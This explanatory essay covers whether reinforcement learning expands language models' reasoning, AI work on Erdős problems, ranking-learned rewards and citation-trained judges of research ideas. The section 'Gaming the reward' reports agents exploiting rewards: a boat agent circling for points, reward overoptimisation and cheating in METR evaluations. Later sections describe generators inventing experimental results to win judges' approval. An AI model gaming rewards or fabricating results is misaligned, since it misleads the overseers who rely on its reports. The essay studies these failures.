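A language model working on mathematics has no opponent of its own level, so developers use a program to check its answers and reward the correct ones. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model to solve new problems or only makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already find by luck.

The usual test gives the base model and the trained model k attempts at each problem and counts the problems each solves at least once, a score called pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, as in best-of-n selection. The following invented example has two problems.

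| Model | Problem A | Problem B | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

Training made the model six times as accurate on a single attempt but left it unable to solve problem B. The base model does better when given 14 or more attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) found this pattern in real models. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them when the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each.

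The base models could already generate the solutions that the models trained with reinforcement learning produced. Six popular reinforcement learning algorithms performed similarly. Models that learned from a stronger teacher's solutions did gain new ways of reasoning, so in these experiments imitation added more ability than reinforcement learning.

Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems, and found that the base model had at least one sound solution to most of them. Checking the reasoning matters because a model with enough attempts will guess some answers correctly. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time.

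*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes correct solutions that the base model has a realistic chance of producing from those it would almost never produce. Reinforcement learning gave the model a realistic chance of producing some solutions in the second group, but it generally made a larger number in the first group very unlikely.

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) disputes the conclusion that such training can't expand what a model can do. The researchers argued that earlier experiments had stopped too early and relied too much on mathematics, on which models have already been heavily trained. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer, on a mixture that included mathematics, code and logic puzzles. The trained model beat its base model at every k they tried, and solved some kinds of puzzle that the base model always failed. *Curriculum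 Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims gains beyond the base model, from training on easier problems before harder ones. This could help because a model gets no reward for a hard problem it never solves, but may sometimes solve it after learning easier ones.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so the base model can technically already produce anything. But if people make each of ten good choices 20% of the time, a model that imitates them would make all ten only about once in ten million attempts. A test that gives the base model 1,000 attempts would almost certainly miss this, so making all ten choices would count as a new ability. Testing with many attempts also overstates the base model's ability, because someone has to recognise the one correct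 answer among hundreds.

The results of Yue and colleagues are good evidence that short training on mathematics mostly brings out what small models can already do. The earlier example, in which training nearly doubled the number of AIME attempts a small model got right, is consistent with this, but also with the model gaining new abilities. *ProRL* suggests that the limit on what a model can do is not fixed. None of these experiments used the largest models, which have since solved previously unsolved problems.

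### Open problems

Claims of this kind need checking. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved math problems posed by Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

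Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, later built a stricter test with Bloom's help. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the test's 68 problems, all open in August 2026. Bloom chose them from 652 unsolved problems as the most interesting and difficult. The model must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

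A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. It found a counterexample to one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI also ran attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which don't count towards the score. Over all its attempts, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. It solved the original two in all ten attempts at them, a third in two of four attempts, and the other two in one of three attempts each. All 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed. Most of those problems got between two and five attempts, which is too few to rule out that Astra could sometimes solve them. A model that solves a problem one time in ten will fail three times in a row 73% of the time.

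The Lean requirement probably lowers the score. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture, about distances between points in the plane, its written proof was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version was 1.2 million lines. On the other hand, the models had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, and Bloom's selection covers only one small area of mathematics.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that it describes as significantly more capable than Astra. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive public service. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath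 Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of its 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in this release.

Some of the manuscripts are unreliable. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted Lean code for 127 of the 372. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) later reported that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the unchecked proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

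Even if many fail, the Lean-checked results are strong evidence that models can now produce work that isn't in their training data. On those problems, the models did better than anyone had before. That doesn't make them better mathematicians in general than the best people, since OpenAI's model left more than 90% of its problems unsolved and Astra solved 3% of Bloom's selection.

Bloom's comments on the distance conjecture suggest how a model can outperform the people it learned from. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture and tried to prove it, while the model kept looking for a counterexample with known techniques. *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* quotes Bloom as saying that AI often succeeds by "persevering down the paths that a human may have dismissed". A majority vote of mathematicians would have rejected this approach, but a reward for a correct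 result doesn't depend on an approach's popularity, though the model still has to try the approach often enough to find out that it works.

### What the companies disclose

These results don't show how much of the new ability comes from reinforcement learning, because companies disclose little about how they train their best models. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) covers an earlier model that scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Alexander Wei of OpenAI credited "general-purpose reinforcement learning" and more computation while the model answers. His colleague Noam Brown gave no technical details.

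OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company used its model in more detail than how it trained it. The problem is whether the equations for fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit, even when the motion starts smoothly. OpenAI says its agents found such a case after about 88 hours. The model had been training since 28 August, and OpenAI switched the agents to a further-trained version partway through. The paper does not describe the rewards, the training problems or the share of training that used reinforcement learning.

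Selection among many attempts and human guidance contributed to the result, along with training. The successful group had about 10,000 copies of the model working on the problem. OpenAI staff gave different groups different versions of the question, moved agents from other problems to this one after an encouraging partial result, and passed the most useful insights between groups.

OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper in the October release came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company didn't publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem. But *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes a line from the prompt that told the model to resolve the problem even if it was open. Sutherland thinks people should treat the single-agent claim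 as unverified until they can replicate it with the model.

OpenAI also hasn't published the problems that the model failed to solve. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. If so, 372 out of 4,000 may be a poorer estimate of its chance of solving a problem that someone else chooses.

### Rewards learned from rankings

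Many tasks have no checker or winner, but people can still say which of two attempts is better. A program can learn a reward from such rankings and then optimise it. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) did this with T-REX, a method they describe in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations*. A network gives every situation in a recorded attempt a score, and S is the total for the attempt. Training adjusts the network so that it predicts the rankings, using

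probability that attempt i ranks above attempt j = exp(S_i) / (exp(S_i) + exp(S_j))

If a model gives demonstrations i and j total rewards of 3 and 2, the predicted probability that i ranks higher is 73%. If i does rank higher, training increases the difference between the totals. A second model then learns by reinforcement to get the highest total it can. In Atari games and simulated movement tasks, Brown and colleagues reported scores often more than twice those of the best demonstration.

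The gain comes from extrapolating the ranking. Suppose a simulated robot walked 10, 20 and 30 metres in three recorded attempts, and someone ranked the longest walk best. The network can fit this ranking by giving a higher score for distance, and a robot that optimises the score may walk 100 metres. But if the robot also leaned further forward in the longer walks, a score for leaning would fit the ranking equally well, and a robot that optimises that score would learn to lean forward until it falls over.

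D-REX is a later method that doesn't need human rankings. Huo, Wang and Xu (2023) describe it in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*. It trains an imitator on the demonstrations, then makes the imitator act at random some fraction of the time, say 0%, 20% or 40%. It ranks the results by assuming that more randomness makes them worse. This resembles the chess models that improved when voting removed scattered mistakes, except that D-REX learns how much the mistakes worsen results and can extend the trend to outperform the original imitator.

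Huo and colleagues point out that D-REX ignores how large the differences in noise are, and they weight the comparisons to correct for this. They also prove a condition under which a model will beat the average return of its demonstrations, though not necessarily the best demonstrator. The condition is easier to meet when the demonstrations are further from the best possible, the task is shorter, and the learned reward is closer to the true one. They report that their method outperformed both the demonstrations and rival methods on Atari games and simulated robots.

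Reward models for chatbots usually use the same formula to learn from people's comparisons of answers. A chatbot can therefore learn to write answers that people prefer to anything they would have written themselves. But if people prefer a confident wrong answer, the reward model will learn that preference too.

### Gaming the reward

Reinforcement learning maximises the reward that the program computes, whether or not this is what the developers wanted. In 2016, OpenAI described an agent trained on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

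Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this develops with a learned reward. A large reward model stood in for human judges and labelled examples for a smaller one, and language models then optimised the smaller one's score. The larger model's score typically rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n selection, it followed

true score = d × (α − β × d)

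where d grows with the distance between the optimised model and the original, and α and β are constants. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true score peaks at d = 2 and is back where it started at d = 4. For reinforcement learning, the formula has log d in place of the second d. Larger reward models, trained on more comparisons, could withstand more optimisation before the true score fell.

Gaming also distorts tests of finished models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, it found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted cheating. Suppose that in 100 attempts a model solves 50 tasks properly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 62.5% if the evaluators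 discard those attempts. The estimated task length changes with the success rate.

Mathematical proofs leave less room for this. Epoch AI runs each submission in an isolated container, and the checker accepts it only if it proves the exact original statement using only permitted axioms. The remaining weak points are bugs in the checking software and mistakes in the statement. If someone translates a conjecture into Lean incorrectly, a model may prove an easy, uninteresting claim instead. Epoch AI had AI systems translate 18 of its 68 conjectures, and Bloom then checked those translations.

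Few subjects have a checker that can pass or fail each answer. TechSpot notes that training on pass-or-fail results is harder to apply in creative work and ethics, where correctness is less clear. Developers there have to reward a substitute, such as a judge's opinion, and the model can learn to satisfy the judge without doing better work.

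## Citations as a training signal for research judgement

For research ideas, citations are an obvious substitute reward. They are public and plentiful, and they show which work other researchers used, or at least mentioned. But they take years to accumulate and depend on much besides the quality of the idea.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to train one model to judge research and another to propose it. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and they measure impact by a paper's expected number of citations. By this measure, a mistaken paper has high impact if hundreds of other papers cite it to refute it.

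### Learning to pick the more cited paper

Tong and colleagues started from 2.1 million papers published up to 2024 on arXiv, a free archive that mostly covers physics, mathematics and computer science. They paired papers from the same narrow subject category and similar dates. They kept a pair for training if the more cited paper led by at least 8 citations and the lead was at least 30% of that paper's citations. Papers with 20 and 12 citations would qualify, but papers with 100 and 75 would not. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

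The judge is a language model that reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations. It makes eight attempts at each pair, and reinforcement learning gives each attempt a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The best judge has 30 billion parameters. The table shows its accuracy before and after this training.

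| Test | Pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers like those in training | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention in news and social media | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology papers from another archive | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the first of these tests without any such training. With 1,000 pairs, a lead of about one point could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4 was better at computer science (87.5% against 83.5%), and the trained judge was better at mathematics and physics.

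### How hard the tests are

Language models often favour whichever option they read first. Tong and colleagues therefore presented every pair in both orders and counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the right paper both times. A model that guesses independently each time scores about 25%, and one that always chooses the first paper scores 0%. The judge's accuracy in a single order must be between 82.7% and 91%, so this rule makes its score look lower than ordinary accuracy would.

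The same rule exaggerates how much weak models learned. The score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 5.3% to 61.9%. Before training, its accuracy in a single order was at most 53% and probably not much lower, which is close to guessing. Much of its gain of 57 points may come from learning to give the same answer in both orders.

The pairs are easy to judge. In the main test, one paper in each pair had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. For the ICLR test, the researchers dropped papers on which reviewers disagreed or lacked confidence, then compared the top tenth by score with the bottom tenth. The median gap was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. A researcher choosing between two reasonable projects faces a much harder choice, and these results give little idea of how well the judge would make it.

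Another problem is hindsight. In one example, the judge correctly prefers a 2015 paper on quantum algorithms and writes that the method is "cited in thousands of papers". In another, it writes that a technique from 2010 has become a standard tool in particle physics. The judge is using information from after these papers came out, which nobody had when they were new.

The test on 2025 papers reduces this problem. Some of those papers came out after the release of the model that Tong and colleagues started from, so that model's training data can't have covered them. On 194 pairs from September to December 2025, training raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%. This is good evidence that the judge learned something that applies to new papers.

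However, the citation counts used for training seem to run until about December 2025, so they reflect which subjects were popular that year. Someone choosing a project in January 2025 would not have had that information. The test also measures early popularity rather than long-term impact, because the researchers counted the new papers' citations in July 2026, when the papers from the last four months of 2025 were 7 to 11 months old.

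### What a citation count measures

Citation counts partly reflect how popular a topic is, and the judge has learned this. It preferred a report on a language model to a paper on formal verification (proving that software is correct) because more people work on language models. It also preferred Google's report on Gemini 2.5 to a paper on extracting information from documents, and its reasons included Google's "brand power". The judge is not shown author names, but an abstract can still reveal that a paper comes from a famous lab.

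Tong and colleagues built two further tests to check for such shortcuts. One has 541 pairs in which both papers are linked to the same computer scientist and come from the same quarter and subject category. The other has 245 pairs of papers on similar topics, matched by comparing numerical summaries of their titles and abstracts. Across the two tests and two sizes of judge, training raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points.

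So the judge learned more than which authors, institutions and broad topics attract citations. But training raised accuracy less on the controlled tests than on the main test, where the gains were 13.0 points for the larger judge and 19.2 for the smaller one. This suggests that part of the improvement came from such shortcuts, although the two sets of pairs also differ in other ways. The controls are also loose, since two papers by the same professor can have very different co-authors, and two papers on similar topics can differ in how fashionable they are. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their controls can't remove every bias.

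Other systems use authors' standing explicitly. *LLM4Impact* (2026) predicts citations from a paper's venue, institution, authors and references as well as its text. That makes sense for forecasting citations, but it would be a poor way to reward ideas, because an idea's quality doesn't depend on who had it.

The delay in citations is a more serious problem for anyone looking for important work. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013) found in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* that papers with the same number of citations after five years had widely different long-term totals. Early and long-term citations are correlated for most papers, but the correlation breaks down for the most cited discoveries. The papers that matter most in the long run are therefore the hardest to recognise from their early citations. If one paper has 60 citations after two years and another has 15, a judge trained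 on those counts learns that the first is better, even if the second eventually gets ten times as many citations as the first.

A topic's popularity may even be a bad sign for new work on it. *Correlated Impact Dynamics in Science* (2023) measured citations 30 years after publication and found that highly cited papers tend to build on references that also became highly cited. But among papers whose references reached the same long-term total, those with more impact tended to have references that were less cited when the papers cited them. If this is causal, papers gain impact by building on good work before it becomes popular, and a judge that rewards popular topics would favour papers that build on it afterwards.

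Citation counts depend partly on luck, such as whether an influential reader happens to notice a paper. A judge can't predict this from the abstract, so the resulting errors tend to average out over many pairs, like the random errors in a teacher's labels. The judge does learn the effects of topic and author standing, because these are predictable.

Suppose that quality explains 20% of the variation in citations (on a logarithmic scale), topic 40%, author standing 10% and luck 30%, and that these are independent. A judge that captures everything except luck has a correlation of √0.7, or 0.84, with citations, but its correlation with quality is √(0.2/0.7), or 0.53. If it compares only ideas on the same topic, its correlation with quality rises to √(0.2/0.3), or 0.82. These shares are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows how a judge can be good at predicting citations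 and much worse at recognising quality.

In *MIRAI*, Li and Jacobson (2026) predict a paper's citations with a network that reads only its title, abstract and date. For papers from early 2021, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.62 with citations over five years. Li and Jacobson did not adjust for field, so some of this correlation comes from differences in citation rates between fields. The correlation was only 0.47 for PageRank, which gives more weight to citations from influential papers. Predictions were better over longer periods, probably because early counts are noisier.

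### Training a generator with the judge's verdicts

Tong and colleagues then used a judge to reward a second model, the generator. For each of 4,000 highly cited papers from January to July 2025, the generator wrote eight follow-up ideas, each a title and abstract. The judge compared every pair of ideas for a paper, 28 in all, and an idea's reward was the share of its seven comparisons that it won. The judge was the smaller one, which has 4 billion parameters and was 77.3% accurate on the main test.

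To evaluate the generator, the researchers took 200 other papers from the same months and had the generator and its untrained version each propose an idea. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro then voted on which idea would get more citations. They repeated this with 200 papers from August to December. The table shows how often the 30-billion-parameter generator won.

| Reward during training | Papers from January to July | Papers from August to December |
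|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on citations | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| The same judge before that training | 73.0% | 70.5% |

If training had no effect, the generator would win 50% of the time. On the earlier papers, it won 73% of the time when trained with a judge that had never learned from citation counts, and 81.5% with a judge that had. Training the judge on citations therefore added 8.5 points on these papers, and it added 12.5 on the later ones. This gain is probably real, since it appears in both sets, but most of the improvement came from something other than learning from citations.

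A likely explanation is that the generator learned to write ideas that language models prefer. The judge used in training and the three evaluators used afterwards received the same prompt for comparing ideas. Goel and colleagues found that capable language models tend to make similar mistakes, so if an idea exploits one model's weaknesses, the others may well prefer it too.

The abstracts also report results that don't exist. One of the generator's proposals describes a training method that recovers more correct answers across mathematics, code and scientific problems, although nobody had run it. Such a claim in a published abstract is evidence that the idea worked, but the generator can produce any claim without an experiment. One reason Gemini 3 Pro gave for preferring this proposal was that it was "better-branded". Tong and colleagues defend their evaluation by noting that the three models'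 majority vote is 84.4% accurate on pairs of real papers, but that accuracy may not carry over to invented findings.

Tong and colleagues also compared the trained generator's ideas with ideas from the three evaluators. The generator's ideas won 61.0% of the time against GPT-5.2's, 58.5% against GLM-5's and 43.0% against Gemini 3 Pro's. These results are hard to interpret because each evaluator helped judge contests that included its own ideas. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has carried out any of the generator's ideas, so there is no evidence yet that they are better research.

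Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, criticise this approach for comparing papers with different aims, which lets a judge rely on a popular topic or an impressive description of results. They used a language model to extract a research goal and an idea for reaching it from each of about 100,000 computer science papers, leaving out the results. They gave each idea one of five labels based on the paper's citations per year, from "very low" (at most about 0.3) to "very high" (40 or more).

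The reward model reads a goal and an idea and predicts the label. It was exactly right 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing. But each goal comes from a single paper, so the model rarely if ever sees a good and a bad idea for the same goal. It could do fairly well just by learning which goals are popular. This weakness matters less when the reward model is used to train a generator, because the generator's ideas are compared only with other ideas for the same goal.

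Kale and colleagues first trained the generator to imitate the ideas in their dataset, then trained it with the reward model. Three language models judged whether each idea was impactful compared with the one in the original paper.

| Evaluator | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
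| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| Majority vote | 30.7% | 26.6% | 51.7% |

Imitation alone made little difference, as one would expect, because the dataset includes nearly as many ignored papers as influential ones. Reinforcement learning helped according to all three evaluators, but their estimates of how many ideas are impactful differ so much that the percentages mean little beyond the ranking. Results were removed from the training data, but the generator still invented them. In an example about detecting fake faces, the trained model described its idea as achieving the best performance so far on two standard tests.

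Li and Jacobson tried selecting among a model's proposals instead of training the model. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 combine an influential older paper with a promising recent one into 32 new proposals, and MIRAI chose the one with the highest predicted impact. In a comparison version, Haiku chose both the recent papers and the best proposal.

In 300 trials, GPT-5.4 rated Haiku's choice better 62.0% of the time and MIRAI's 22.0%, with the rest tied. When MIRAI was the evaluator, its own choice won 96.3% of the time, as expected, since it had picked the proposal it scored highest. GPT-5.4 rated MIRAI's choice better than a single proposal based on a randomly chosen recent paper 48.3% of the time and worse 36.0% of the time. So selecting with a citation predictor seems better than not selecting, but the best selection method depends on the evaluator.

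### Language models as judges of ideas

These experiments rely on language models to recognise good ideas, and there is reason to doubt that they can. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) compares models' novelty scores with human experts' on 1,381 ideas, and finds that models avoid calling an idea "not novel" and look for something new in it even when there is nothing. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) tested models on the same ideas and found that most of their scores were 3 or 4 out of 5. The best model's score for matching the experts, averaged over the five levels, was 17.1 out of 100, while random guessing would get 20 if all five levels were equally common.

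*Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) found that rewriting the abstracts of 20 *Nature Communications* papers raised their ratings from AI reviewers, although the research had not changed. A generator trained against such a reviewer could also raise its ratings by writing better abstracts for ordinary ideas.

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) compared a language model's opinions with what researchers later published. A model wrote 100 ideas after reading papers from before June 2023, and another 100 without reading any. Jiang searched 27,589 later papers for close matches and scored each idea by the citations and venue of its best match, or zero if it had none.

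A language model gave the two groups of ideas almost the same overall rating, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. When the ideas were compared with the later papers, those based on reading scored 2.5 times as high as the others (0.297 against 0.119), and 81% of them had a match, compared with 42% of the others. Within that group, the ideas that the language model rated higher for novelty and impact tended to score slightly lower against the later papers (correlations of −0.29 and −0.23). Vague, grand proposals often got high ratings but matched none of the later papers.

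This doesn't prove the language model was wrong. Jiang acknowledges that the method rewards conformity, since an idea nobody else had scores zero, however good it is. The method resembles a majority vote in this respect. The generator's training data also ran until December 2023, six months after the cutoff, so the data may have included some of the papers the generator was supposed to anticipate.

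Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, addressed part of this objection by adding expert reviewers who didn't know who had written what. They gave six language models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 proposals with papers the same research communities published in 2026. The models reached about 18% of the human level at matching ideas and 26% at matching the literature cited.

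The reviewers thought the models' proposals were closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in their chance of success. Proposals that matched no human paper did worst. This suggests most of the unmatched ideas were weak rather than overlooked, though reviewers may also undervalue unfamiliar approaches.

One way to avoid these problems is to train judges on experimental results. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of machine-learning ideas with known results on the same standard test. An 8-billion-parameter model learned to pick the better performer 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) trained GPT-4.1 similarly on 6,000 pairs.

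A test result is a cleaner label than citations because it doesn't depend on the authors' fame or on how fashionable the topic is. But it covers only ideas that aim to raise a score on an existing test, and it doesn't measure whether that aim was worth pursuing. *SciImpact* (2026) broadens the label by having models predict awards, patents, media coverage and the use of code and datasets as well as citations. Those measures have biases of their own, but a paper that does well on several of them is less likely to owe its success entirely to one bias.

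### Asking directly for a highly cited idea

A simpler method would be to put the citation label in front of each idea during imitation training, then prompt the model for an idea labelled "very high". Chess models condition on ratings in this way, and the Decision Transformer conditions on a target score. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to do this with research ideas. Kale and colleagues argue for systems that are "explicitly conditioned on impact", but their generator is given only the research goal, and the citation label affects it only through the reward model. Li and Jacobson describe generating ideas optimised for impact as "largely unexplored".

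Under the rule for success conditioning, asking the model for "very high" citations would multiply each idea's probability by its chance of becoming very highly cited, divided by the average chance for ideas with the same goal. Dividing by that average removes the effect of the goal's popularity, which is an advantage over a judge that compares papers with different aims. The label would still favour ideas typical of famous laboratories and mark some lucky papers as successes.

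The gain from one such request would probably be modest. Suppose 5% of the ideas for some goal are better ones that each have a 30% chance of becoming very highly cited, while the rest have a 10% chance. Asking for "very high" would raise the share of better ideas from 5% to about 14%. Reinforcement learning could raise it much further, but it would also exploit the reward model's errors more.

Kale and colleagues' dataset already has the goals, ideas and labels for such an experiment. A fair test would train a model only on papers and citations from before some date, then compare the ideas it produces when asked for "very high" and "very low" ones. If the two sets were equally good, the model would have learned nothing useful from the label. Language-model evaluators would be a weak way to tell, for the reasons above, so someone would have to carry out at least some of the ideas.

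## Choosing research directions when results are rare and late

The surest way to test a research idea is to carry it out, which is slow. AlphaGo Zero could learn from millions of quick games, but a researcher gets far fewer tries. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas for small projects on language models. The researchers averaged about 15 papers each, and a single idea took them 103 hours.

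Finishing a project often doesn't settle its value either. Early citations are a poor guide to which papers are most important, and experts disagree even about finished work. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

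A few research directions are also likely to be worth far more than the rest. The methods that let a chess or mathematics model outperform its training data work much less well under these conditions, and one makes performance worse.

### Voting on proposals

Suppose 0.5% of researchers would choose a direction worth 50, in some unit of importance, and the rest would choose directions worth 1. A perfect imitator sampled at temperature 1 averages 0.005 × 50 + 0.995 × 1, or about 1.25, the same as the researchers. Near temperature 0, it almost always proposes the most popular direction, which is worth 1. Lowering the temperature improved the chess models, but here it stops the model from proposing the direction worth 50.

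The vote would find the good direction only if no ordinary one attracted more than 0.5% of researchers, which is unlikely in a field with fashionable topics. Popularity can also lower a direction's value, because a project is worth less if a thousand other people are already working on it, whereas a chess move is just as good however many players would make it.

Sampling 200 proposals at temperature 1 still produces the good direction at least once 63% of the time. The problem is then to recognise it among the 200.

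### Voting on comparisons

A vote can help with recognition if the judges vote on which of two proposals is better, rather than on what they would work on. A judge who would never have thought of the direction worth 50 may still prefer it to an ordinary one. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 independent judges are each right 55% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time.

Suppose 256 proposals include one worth 50, and the judges run an eight-round knockout tournament. The good proposal wins all eight rounds with probability 0.84^8, or about 25%. The winner is worth about 13 on average, compared with about 1.2 for a proposal picked at random. With 1,001 judges, the good proposal would win the tournament more than 99% of the time.

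The tournament with 101 judges needs 25,755 judgements. At nine minutes each, these would take human experts about 3,900 hours, though language models could make them cheaply. The calculation depends on the judges making independent mistakes.

### When judges share their mistakes

As in chess, voting can't remove mistakes that most of the voters share. If the worse proposal looks better to most judges in 40% of comparisons, even a very large panel is right only 60% of the time.

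Some evidence suggests that experts' mistakes are of this kind. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues gave 25 language researchers 45 pairs of ideas and asked which idea in each pair had performed better on standard tests. Five researchers with relevant backgrounds judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each. The majority's choice was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Even the best researcher on each topic, picked after the fact, was right only 60% of the time.

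The researchers agreed with their own majority 75.1% of the time, slightly more than the 69% or so expected from five people flipping coins. But their shared opinion didn't predict which idea was better. Wen and colleagues also found that experts often preferred a mathematically complex idea that performed worse.

The test had only 45 pairs, so the majority's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 64%, and Wen and colleagues deliberately chose a challenging set. There is also evidence that reviewers make independent errors, which voting can remove. Kirgis and colleagues report that half of the variation in NeurIPS review scores was subjective, and a larger committee would average out some of it. Voting would not remove the opinions that reviewers share, which could be right or merely fashionable.

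Language models make poor independent judges because copies of one model share its mistakes, and different models tend to make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this could cause problems in AI safety research, much of which consists of "fuzzy" tasks whose results are hard to check. Those results could look convincing but contain serious errors that both people and AI agents miss.

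### Labels, personas and selection

If every recorded choice of direction had an accurate label of its value, one round of training on those labels would raise the probability of the good direction in proportion to its value. The good direction's share of choices would rise from 0.5% to 0.25/1.245, or about 20%, and the average value would rise from 1.25 to about 10.8.

Such labels would require records of what researchers chose, what else they considered and how their choices turned out, including the failures that journals seldom publish. The citation counts that Tong and colleagues used are the closest available substitute. Labels also go out of date. A direction that was excellent in 2015 may be exhausted by now, so the model would have to learn what made it a good choice at the time.

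To choose research projects well, a model prompted to act as an expert would need training text that shows how good researchers choose theirs. In published papers, researchers usually justify their direction after the work has succeeded and leave out the projects they turned down. Personas have changed the tone of models' answers more reliably than the accuracy, so asking a model for a famous scientist's next project may only produce a proposal in that scientist's style.

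Selection needs only a judge, not such records. If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with true value, the proposal it scores highest out of ten is on average 0.3 × 1.54, or 0.46 standard deviations better than a random one. This judge would pick the better of two random proposals about 60% of the time.

Even 0.3 may be too high. In the study by Si and colleagues, experts scored ideas before anyone carried them out, and other experts scored the finished projects. The correlation between the two overall scores was 0.16 for ideas written by people and −0.09 for ideas from a language model. The correlation between scores for excitement was −0.32 for the model's ideas. These figures come from only 19 human ideas and 24 model ideas, so a true correlation of 0.3 between the overall scores is still possible. The scores of the finished projects are also opinions, and their errors weaken the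 measured correlation.

The formula also assumes that value follows a normal distribution, which is far from true when a few directions are worth 50 and the rest 1. The table gives the average value of the selected proposal in that example. The weak judge scores good directions one standard deviation higher, on average, than ordinary ones.

| Proposals | Normal formula, perfect judge | Actual value, perfect judge | Actual value, weak judge |
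|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
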